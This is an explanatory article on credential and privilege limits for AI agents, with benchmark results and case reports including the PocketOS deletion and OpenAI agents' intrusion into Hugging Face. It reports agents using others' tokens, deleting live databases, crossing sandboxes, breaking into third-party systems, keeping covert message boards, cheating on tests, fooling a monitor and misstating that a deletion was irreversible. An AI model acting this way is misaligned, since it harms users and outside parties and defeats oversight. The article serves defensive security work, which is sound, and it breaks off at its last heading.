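# Credential and privilege boundaries for AI agents that overreach

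## Where does an AI agent's access come from?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task on a computer, such as repairing software or filling in an expense form, without a person directing each step. To do this, the agent has to read and change files, run other programs, and call online services that require a credential, such as a password or token. On a developer's own machine, this access usually comes from the account of the person who started the agent, and it usually covers far more than the task needs. Agents sometimes find and use credentials that the task never called for. Credential and privilege boundaries are the limits that engineers build so that such an action fails, or does little harm if it succeeds.

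### Model, harness and tools

The language model inside an agent only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, gives it tools, runs its commands and applies permission rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. If the model requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder, the harness runs it, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies to the user instead of requesting another tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

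The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for people who use Anthropic's coding agent on university computers, explains that the model never acts on the machine directly; it requests a tool, and the tool acts. Engineers can therefore put a check between the request and the action, whatever the model has written. Not every tool goes through the same check. Codex has a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach, but Bolin notes that it covers only Codex's own command-running tool. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside services to a model, have to enforce their own limits.

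Coding agents work mainly by editing files and running text commands, while GUI agents read a graphical screen, click and type. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, treat both as models that call tools in a loop, where the tool may be a desktop, a web browser or a phone. For access control, the important difference is that a text command usually names its operation, while a click gives only a position on the screen. The button there might save a draft or delete an account, so Christodorescu and colleagues consider it senseless to write access rules in terms of clicks and keystrokes. A GUI agent may also need no password or key of its own, since it can work in a browser where the user has already logged in.

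### A failing test and a pull request

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test and open a pull request, which is a proposed code change that colleagues review before it joins the shared code. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a paper from the network company Cloudflare, gives a bug-fix pull request as an example of work people hand to agents. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the likely steps for the repair: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The agent must also send its changes to GitHub, which hosts the code, as a new branch (a separate line of changes) and ask GitHub to create the pull request.

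For this task, the agent needs only enough access to read and write one project folder, run the test command, and push a branch and open a pull request in one repository.

The laptop also holds several credentials that aren't needed to fix a test. A cloud administrator key, left over from an outage last month, can create or delete any server or database in the company's account. A token for Slack, the workplace chat service, can read and post messages as the developer. A colleague's GitHub token sits in a configuration file, where the two of them put it while debugging together. The browser is logged in to the developer's email and to the cloud provider's control panel.

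### Credentials and where they lie

Authentication verifies who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, illustrates the difference with an airline. A reservation agent and a boarding agent can both prove who they are, and both may make and cancel bookings, but only the boarding agent may print the passenger list for certain flights.

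A credential is anything that proves to a computer system that a user or program has the right to act. Its scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, like a train ticket with no name on it. An agent working on a developer's machine may come across all of the following.

| Credential | What it does | Where it usually lies |
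|---|---|---|
| API key | Lets a program call an online service on behalf of an account, often with no expiry date | An environment variable, a `.env` file in the project, or the provider's own credentials file |
| Personal access token | Stands in for a user's password when a program contacts a service such as GitHub | An environment variable, or the settings file of a command-line tool |
| OAuth token | Gives an application limited access to an account after the user consents; it often expires within hours | The application's files, or the operating system's password store |
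| SSH key | Proves identity to remote servers and code hosts by means of a private file | The `.ssh` folder in the user's home directory |
| Service account key | Identifies a program rather than a person | A downloaded key file, or an environment variable |
| Login cookie | Keeps a browser logged in to a website | The browser's profile folder |

An environment variable is a named value that a program passes to the programs it starts, so a command can receive a secret without opening a file. Anthropic explains how to shield credentials from Claude Code's commands using the examples of the credentials file for Amazon's cloud, the SSH folder, and the environment variables that hold tokens for GitHub and for npm, a library of JavaScript packages.

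Scope varies widely across these types. A GitHub token can cover a single repository. Service accounts tend to have much broader access, because companies designed them for permanent software such as a payroll system. Silverlock observes that they often carry broad scopes and long-lived keys, which remain in memory, logs or environment variables after the few minutes an agent may need them. A login cookie is even less selective, since it normally carries the user's whole session. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent that a user has told to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, another code-hosting service. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but the logged-in session allows it to do everything else the user can do on the site.

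### Why the agent inherits it all

When the developer starts an agent from a terminal, the operating system runs the harness under the developer's user account. Each command the harness launches runs under the same account and receives the same environment variables, unless something removes them. When a command tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether the file's permissions allow that account to open it. It ordinarily doesn't check which program is opening the file or why. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning access that a program has because of the account it runs under, without naming or presenting any particular permission.

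Ordinary file permissions don't stop an agent from reading files that its user can read. Anthropic says that on Linux, Claude Code keeps its API keys in a file that only the owner's account can read or write. This shuts out other people who use the machine, but an unrestricted command that the agent runs has the same access as the owner. Anthropic states the general rule in its documentation: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

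An agent can inherit more than the user's own rights, as the colleague's GitHub token shows. The developer may have no permission to change the colleague's private repositories, but the token grants it, and the token is in a file the developer can read. Using the token also makes it harder to trace who did what. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "principal" for the entity to which a system grants authority, and which is therefore the unit of accountability. An agent that runs as the developer is not a principal in its own right, so GitHub would log its work under the developer's name, or under the name of a colleague who was not at the keyboard.

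Harnesses narrow this inheritance to differing degrees. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves edits and most commands. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode, a second model reviews actions and blocks those it classes as unsafe. Anthropic warns that a command the user approves in manual mode can write anywhere the user's account can. Claude Code's operating-system sandbox for commands is off by default. Even when it is on, commands can read almost the entire computer, and users have to write their own list of credentials to block because Anthropic does not supply one. OpenAI's Codex is more restrictive by default on a local machine, where its commands have no network access and can write only to the active workspace. Under those defaults, a command that read the cloud key could not use it to contact the cloud provider until somebody approved a network connection.

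### Least privilege

The standard remedy for surplus access is the principle of least privilege. As Saltzer and Schroeder formulated it, every user and program should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was that this "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", and improper use was a secondary concern. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

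Two other principles from the same list apply to the laptop. Under "fail-safe defaults", a system denies access by default and lists what it permits, instead of allowing everything except what it forbids. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that mistakes in rules that grant access are noticed sooner, because they tend to block something legitimate and somebody complains, while mistakes in rules that forbid access tend to let something through, possibly for years. The developer who tries to list every secret the agent must not read will probably remember the cloud key and forget the colleague's token. "Complete mediation" requires the system to check every access to every object, so that no route to a file or service bypasses the check.

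*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to language-model agents and stresses that an agent should give up any extra right as soon as the action that required it is over. For the pull request, the agent would get permission to push to one repository, and that permission would lapse once the request is open.

It is hard to work out the smallest set of privileges an agent needs. An ordinary phone app does a fixed range of things, so its developer can declare its permissions in advance and others can inspect the code to check whether it needs them. An agent has no such fixed program. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the privileges it should have depend on a request in everyday language, and that the next message can change them. In their GitLab example, the user first asks the agent to comment on an issue and then asks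 for a summary of the same issue, which requires read access but no longer requires write access.

### Overreach and its neighbours

An AI agent overreaches when it uses access or takes an action that its task did not authorise, without an attacker telling it to. Suppose an agent's push fails because the developer's GitHub token has expired. The agent searches the home directory, finds a colleague's token and pushes with that. The test passes and the pull request opens, but nobody agreed to let the agent use that token.

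Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a formal version, under the name "overeager" action. With the symbols simplified, an operation *op* is overeager when

*op* ∉ *A* and (*W*(*op*) ≠ ∅ or *R*(*op*) ∩ *S* ≠ ∅).

Here *A* is the set of actions the user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. *W*(*op*) is whatever the operation changes, *R*(*op*) is whatever it reads, and *S* is a predefined list of sensitive places, such as the SSH folder. The condition is met when the operation lies outside the request and either changes something or reads something sensitive. This excludes intentions the agent never acts on and stray reads of ordinary files.

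Most of the difficulty comes from the word "implicitly". Users rarely say what is off-limits, as Qu and colleagues note, so the agent has to infer the limits of *A* from context. In one of their scenarios, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old-looking backup file, which is the only copy of the production passwords. They class deleting the backup as overeager. A user could equally call it a bad guess about what counted as rubbish, and no definition can settle which it was when the request was vague.

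*SNARE* (2026), a later study of overreach, describes an agent that completes the stated task but also performs unauthorised actions. Qu and colleagues observe that such a run can fully pass the usual tests of coding ability. Anthropic, whose list of threats includes an agent using "a credential it happened to find", says such behaviour is tricky to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

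Three other problems can produce the same damage:

- In prompt injection, an attacker plants text where the agent will read it, perhaps in a comment on the bug report, and the text steers the agent into sending the Slack token to a stranger. This is a form of what security researchers call the confused deputy, a program that somebody leads into using its own authority for a purpose the authority was not given for.
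- In plain error within scope, the agent edits the right file in the right repository and breaks something.
- In deliberate misuse, the developer instructs the agent to read the colleague's private code, and it complies.

A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) makes a similar distinction between attacks on a model, including prompt injection, and the risk that an uncompromised model will itself behave in ways that threaten security. Overreach belongs to the second category. However, the request's examples are models that exploit loopholes in their instructions or pursue misaligned objectives, which are more unusual than an agent borrowing a token to finish a job.

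### One boundary for four problems

A boundary on access can help with all four because it applies to a request whatever the reason behind it. If the cloud administrator key is not on the laptop, the agent cannot use it to delete the production database, whether it is overeager, manipulated by an attacker, mistaken or following the developer's orders. An instruction in the prompt cannot guarantee this. Silverlock accepts that telling an agent to stay away from production helps shape its behaviour, but argues that enforcement belongs in the harness and the network.

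How much a boundary helps depends on the problem. When the agent makes a mistake within its scope, a boundary can only confine the damage, in this case to one project folder and one branch that colleagues have yet to review. The agent's fix may still be wrong. Against deliberate misuse, a boundary matters most when the agent has more access than the person instructing it, as with a shared agent that runs on a broad service account. It helps less against a developer who already holds the administrator key, because that developer can do the harm without an agent.

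Prompt injection is the hardest test, because an attacker will look for gaps. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that many computers of their day had features that prevented mistakes but would not stop a determined user, and they refused to count these as security. Such features are probably too weak to stop overreach as well, even though it involves no attacker, because an agent with no hostile purpose may still make several attempts to get past an obstacle. When a command fails, the harness adds the error message to the conversation, and the model, as Bolin describes, can take the new information into account and try again.

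## How often do agents take access they were not given?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released that February, describes an agent using someone else's credentials. Before the release, Anthropic's staff used versions of the model in their own engineering work and reported anything that worried or surprised them. One of them asked it to open a pull request on GitHub, but the agent had no GitHub login. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched, found a misplaced personal access token on an internal system, and used it, knowing that the token belonged to another person.

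In another case, the agent needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do it. It found a Slack token on the machine it was running on and used it to ask a help bot in a public channel, posting from its user's account. This case is less clear-cut because staff had deliberately given the agent broad permissions on that machine, and the account was the user's own. But nobody had asked the agent to post publicly under the user's name.

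Anthropic also had an older model review roughly 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in internal coding work and found more incidents of this sort, which it describes as occasional. These cases are valuable because they arose in ordinary work, without an attacker or a test designed to provoke them, but Anthropic's description doesn't give a rate. Most of the published rates come from tests and depend heavily on how the researchers set those tests up.

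### Impossible tasks on a screen

Anthropic built one such test for GUI agents by altering computer environments so that the intended way to complete each task no longer worked. Each environment still had an obviously improper shortcut, such as credentials that would get the agent past a login page. A well-behaved agent would stop and tell the user about the problem.

Opus 4.6 took the planted shortcuts slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but it improvised more workarounds. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes wrote one with invented information and sent it. When asked to tag an issue in a code repository that didn't exist, it created the repository and the issue. Neither workaround needed a stolen credential. An agent that may forward emails can generally also write them, so removing surplus credentials from the machine would not have helped.

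Anthropic repeated the test with different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Some encouraged improvisation and others discouraged it. Unlike previous models, Opus 4.6 kept improvising even when the prompt discouraged it.

Instructions worked better in coding than in the GUI test, though the comparison is loose because cheating on a programming problem means faking a solution, which requires no extra access. On programming problems that Anthropic designed to be impossible, Opus 4.6 cheated in 50% of cases when it had minimal instructions. It cheated in 23% when the prompt asked it to report an infeasible task and not to write code that merely satisfies the tests, which is still a high rate given such an explicit request. In a broader set of more than a hundred coding scenarios, extra instructions to check with the user when unsure noticeably reduced reckless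 and destructive actions.

### Setting traps for coding agents

OverEager-Bench, a benchmark by Qu and colleagues, measures overreach in coding agents more directly, using their formal definition of an overeager action. Each scenario has a harmless request, a folder of files, a check for whether the agent finished the job, and a set of "traps", which are rules that detect particular out-of-scope actions such as deleting a password backup.

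Some scenarios would reveal nothing, for instance because even a careful agent would set off every trap. To weed these out, Qu and colleagues ran three scripted behaviours through each candidate scenario: a cautious one, a moderate one and an overeager one. Writing *T* for the set of traps that a behaviour sets off, they kept a scenario only if

*T*(cautious) ⊆ *T*(moderate) ⊆ *T*(overeager), and *T*(cautious) ≠ *T*(overeager).

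More cautious behaviour must therefore never set off additional traps, and the most cautious behaviour must set off fewer than the least cautious. It must also be possible for an agent to finish the task without setting off any. This process left 500 scenarios, which the researchers used for about 7,500 runs with four harnesses and six models. They logged the agent's shell commands and the harness's record of events during each run, since a harness's built-in tools can read and edit files without going through the shell. They then used fixed rules to determine whether any trap had been set off. When a human re-examined 50 runs, the rules had caught everything the human considered overeager, but about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms, all from one type of scenario. The published rates are therefore probably a little high.

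Qu and colleagues found that a benchmark can understate overreach if it tells the agent what the user consented to. An agent given a list of limits only has to follow it, but users rarely supply one. The researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, one with a paragraph stating what the user consented to and one without it. Removing the paragraph raised the overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1% for Claude Code running GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

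The effect of adding a sentence or two about scope is less stable than these figures suggest. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand. When they also varied the phrasing, the number of files and other features across the larger benchmark, the difference for Claude Code with GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. One of the rates without the paragraph, for the model MiniMax-M2.7, was 21.1% in one round and 6.6% in another.

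The choice of harness mattered more. On the three models that all four harnesses ran, Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI had overeager rates of 5.4% to 27.7%. OpenHands, an open-source harness that stops to ask before continuing, had rates of 0.2% to 4.5%. It also completed 74.8% of tasks, slightly more than the other three, so overreaching less didn't appear to reduce the number of tasks it completed. However, the OpenHands rates leave out runs that timed out.

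### The same harnesses, ranked differently

*SNARE*, a follow-up by largely the same researchers, casts doubt on that ranking. While OverEager-Bench gives every agent the same scenarios, SNARE searches a pool of 1,000 for those in which a particular agent is most likely to overreach. The pool covers 24 kinds of overreach and five ways the user might express or withhold consent, which makes 120 combinations.

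SNARE estimates how often the agent overreaches in each combination, using a Beta(*α*, *β*) distribution. Both numbers start at 1. A run with overreach adds 1 to *α*, and a run without it adds 1 to *β*. Before each round, SNARE draws a random value from every distribution and tends to run the combinations with the highest values, a method known as Thompson sampling. It therefore runs combinations that have produced overreach more often, but still sometimes tries those with few runs. Each kind of overreach gets 15 to 30 of an agent's 500 runs. SNARE also adds small pressures to the request or the files to encourage the agent to overreach.

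Overreach occurred in 19.51% of 10,000 runs across four harnesses with five models each. The lowest rate was 4.8%, for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex, and the highest was 57.2%, for OpenHands with GLM-5. Of the 26 scenarios that most reliably led different agents to overreach, 12 involved hoarding credentials. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to move an old database to a new layout, and the project folder contains a file with live production passwords. Agents copied a password into the migration script instead of referring to it by the name of an environment variable, so anyone who later received the script could read the password.

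In a statistical model, the harness accounted for 56.1% of the explained variation in overreach rates, the language model for 20.8%, and the interaction between them for 23.1%. The interaction means that the rates for some pairings can't be predicted from the harness and the language model separately. GLM-5 overreached in 8.0% of runs in Claude Code and 57.2% in OpenHands. The results from both benchmarks therefore support the view that the harness matters more than the model, but they differ on which harness is safer, as the results for Sonnet 4.6 show.

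| Harness running Sonnet 4.6 | Overreach rate in OverEager-Bench (Qu and colleagues) | Overreach rate in *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

Part of the difference comes from what each benchmark counts. SNARE counts any run in which the agent adds or deletes a file without being asked, even if the user would have been happy with the result. SNARE also searches for weak spots, which raises the rates. But both apply to all four harnesses, and neither obviously explains why OpenHands went from the lowest rate to the highest. Until someone explains that change, these figures are a poor basis for choosing a harness.

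### Vague instructions

A third benchmark, UnderSpecBench, tests what agents do when an instruction leaves something out. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a software release, for a total of 2,208 prompts. They varied how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the object, and whether the action would affect a contained system or a shared production system, but kept the files, the tools and the correct action the same. They switched off confirmation prompts, so the agents could act without approval.

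Agents changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the harness and model. The rate was 27.0% to 46.3% across all runs, including those in which the agent asked a question or did nothing.

Vague targets caused the largest drop in correct, in-scope actions. When the instruction identified a unique object, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within scope, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest references, such as "the old one". The potential for harm made almost no difference to whether agents went ahead. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on production systems. Ji and colleagues also found that the harness affects whether a hesitant model asks for help. The model Codex-5.1-mini asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 10.5% in OpenCode,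 an open-source alternative. They suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it.

Many of the cases counted in UnderSpecBench are closer to bad guesses than to attempts to gain extra access. An agent that deletes the wrong branch, for example, may have misinterpreted the request. The distinction matters less to someone designing access limits, because a credential that covers only the staging system would protect production in either case.

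The three benchmarks give figures from 0.2% to 67.8%, and averaging them would be meaningless. The highest figures are shares of the runs in which agents acted, while the others are shares of all runs. SNARE counts an unrequested new file against an agent, but OverEager-Bench may not. Most UnderSpecBench instructions are deliberately vague. The benchmarks also use different models, or different versions of the same ones. *SNARE* describes its results as elicitation rates, meaning how often a determined search can bring the behaviour out. None of the three benchmarks drew its tasks from a representative sample of what developers ask agents to do.

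### Security exercises that went out of bounds

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally discovered overreach while testing seven models on simulated networks where agents practise attacks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions, across 10 of 122 runs, that agents took outside the exercise and aimed at real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

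AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the set-up was more permissive than anything the public can use. It had not told the agents to leave outside parties alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within its scope, although AISI notes that some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

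After Claude models broke into real companies' systems during exercises that were supposed to be offline, Anthropic recreated the circumstances in simulation to measure the behaviour under more controlled conditions. A second model simulated the outside world. The agent had to find a hidden piece of data that it could reach only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The older Opus 4.6 did so in 21%, so the rate has not fallen steadily with newer models.

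A companion test used ordinary software, data and operations tasks that an agent could complete only by probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Agents evidently overreach even when they have not been told to carry out a cyberattack.

Anthropic advises caution about the absolute numbers. The auditor actively tries to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates, and Anthropic doesn't know how often agents doing real work face an impossible task and unclear authority. In every run with a severely harmful action, the agent had correctly concluded that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. This is weak reassurance about real deployments, because in the real incident Mythos 5 also repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on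 the live internet. When Anthropic replayed that incident with stronger signs that the environment was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence became unambiguous.

### Newer models and everyday use

OpenAI wrote a similar test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a rate of 0% for the new model and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards OpenAI applies in its products. OpenAI's *Safety overview* adds that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take excessive access or make unauthorised transactions in realistic browsing and workplace tests.

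Rates from everyday use are far lower than those from tests built around blocked tasks. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, it found occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic puts the rate below 0.01% of monitored completions, about the same as for Mythos 5, the model that took severely harmful actions in 82% of the simulated exercises. Anthropic also reports out-of-bounds actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions for Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong article *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes some in which the model overstated what its user had authorised or launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled.

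A completion is a single response from a model, and one task can involve hundreds. If each of 200 completions carried an independent 0.01% chance of overreach, the chance of at least one during the task would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%.

That is only an illustration, since the published figure is an upper limit and the incidents probably cluster in tasks where something has gone wrong. The monitoring can also miss incidents. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of the real Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Mythos 5.1 scored zero in the simulated sandbox test, but during external testing a partner saw it exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside. Anthropic rates that incident as low in severity.

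### Why agents go looking for access

In many of these cases, something had blocked the agent's intended route. The GitHub agent had no login, the Slack agent had no search tool, and Anthropic's GUI test deliberately removed the correct solution. OpenAI found the same pattern when it investigated the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. Its agents had been working through a security test of 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no model had ever solved. Before and during the intrusion, agents exchanged notes on an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. An unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may be possible, but an agent probably can't easily tell a very hard task from an impossible one.

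Persistence made the problem worse. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that they were more likely to use the message board the longer they could reason about a task. Some were allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's products offer. An agent's set-up can also keep it going. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Opus 4.6 recognised that it could no longer complete its task and tried to stop, but a fault in the harness prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

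Training can teach agents to use workarounds. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, using an interface that couldn't set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. It received a reward for finishing the task, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the intrusion.

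An experiment at Anthropic gives this explanation some causal support. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that rewarded cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did. Anthropic suspects that learned cheating is also the main reason its models differ so much in their attempts to leave a sandbox, but it hasn't confirmed this. Anthropic found no single cause for the self-serving reasoning that Mythos 5 showed in its incident.

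Ignorance of the rules seems to explain less. Opus 4.6 knew that the GitHub token was someone else's. Anthropic reports that analyses of Mythos 5's internal activity indicate that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Some models fail to stop and ask whether they have permission. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional target of its exercise, and it almost never questioned whether it was authorised. When Anthropic replayed key moments of that incident, the model engaged with the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the site stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read material without altering anything. An explicit prohibition in the user's message cut the rate to zero.

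OpenAI reports an even larger effect from changing a model's harness and system prompt. The models in the Hugging Face incident had only a light, generic system prompt. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using Codex's production harness and system prompt, which encourages the model to stay within bounds, could cut the tendency to break into out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold. The experiments changed the harness and prompt together, so they don't show how much each contributed. The result also may not hold for other models or kinds of work, since Opus 4.6 kept improvising in Anthropic's GUI test under a system prompt that told it not to.

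## What happened in the documented incidents?

AI agents have deleted live databases, interrupted a cloud service and broken into other companies' systems. In some of these incidents, the agent did the damage with access that somebody had given it. In others, it used a credential it found while working. The difference matters when designing access because an engineer can remove a surplus credential from the machine but can only narrow what a required one allows.

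### Replit and Kiro: access the agent already had

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to freeze all changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent didn't have to look for a credential because Replit's hosting platform had already connected it to the database so that it could build the application. The same connection allowed it to delete the data.

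This still counts as overreach, because Lemkin had withdrawn permission to change anything. But he had done so only in the conversation, which had no effect on the database connection. The agent also wrongly told him that the deletion was irreversible, but he got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. No one seriously disputes the main facts.

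In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system, and it chose to delete the environment and rebuild it. A tool that customers in part of China use to track their spending was down for 13 hours. Amazon employees described the outage to the Financial Times as an AI agent failure, but Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same outage.

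Both explanations can be true. The permissions allowed the deletion, and Kiro chose it as a repair. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to stress the permissions.

### PocketOS: a token for managing domains

The PocketOS agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, gives the customer's side. Car-rental businesses use PocketOS's software for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

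To do that, the agent needed a credential for Railway. It searched for one and found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request, and in nine seconds Railway deleted the volume, which turned out to hold the production database.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where customers reach its services, but the token could do anything in the company's Railway account. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this, and PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known. Abdelwahab gives Railway's reply in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirms that the token had the broadest scope Railway offers.

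Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and says a project token can be further limited to one environment. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens restrict where the holder can act, but Abdelwahab doesn't mention one that allows domain changes but not storage deletion. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, but it designed them for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

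They also describe the damage differently, mainly because Crane wrote first. He reported that the backups had disappeared with the volume, that the newest copy he could restore was three months old, and that after more than 30 hours Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Rental customers were arriving to collect cars that had no booking on record. Crane spent the day helping businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

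Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The harm was therefore limited to an outage and a great deal of emergency work. Railway's website already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company is also reassessing its token permissions.

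When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weaker evidence than the confession Crane takes it to be, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards, in response to a question. When Anthropic questioned its own models about their incidents, the wording of a question changed the answers. The agent's instructions are better evidence. They included a rule against destructive commands the user hadn't requested, and the rule did not prevent the deletion.

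### OpenAI and Hugging Face: one shared credential, many stolen ones

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 misused access they had been given and used other access they found. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The agents ran in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the open internet. They could install software from an internal package server, and many of OpenAI's workloads shared one credential for that server.

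OpenAI issued the credential so that agents could install packages, but it also let them leave files on the server for other agents to read. From May, agents used it to exchange notes, which OpenAI says required no software vulnerability. In late June, agents exploited a flaw to turn the ordinary credential into administrator access. Their activity became so heavy that the server failed on 4 July.

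OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board without the credential. The permissions they needed to install packages also let them leave messages on the server, which wasn't designed to keep its users apart.

The agents then got past the network boundary and reached the internet. On 10 July, one of them found credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Hugging Face had issued the credentials to the users for their own accounts, but they worked for anyone who held them. The agents could use them to publish under the users' names, but reached Hugging Face's internal systems only by combining them with flaws in its infrastructure.

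Over the next few days, agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that OpenAI later found compromised credentials on four other platforms. One agent proposed a change to a private repository, but the proposal was closed without being merged.

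The scope of each new credential affected how far an agent could go. A temporary credential belonging to one server let an agent read that server's details, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Another credential, belonging to the tool Hugging Face uses to manage access to its clusters (groups of servers), let an agent list about 54 destinations and get an administrator's read-only view of a cluster.

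OpenAI's production safeguards were off during the test, which was meant to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran without the filters that block cyberattacks, without the system prompts OpenAI uses in its products, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks actions that need extra permission. OpenAI tested auto-review, its own product, in preliminary experiments and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. The model responsible for most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

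### What the independent investigation found

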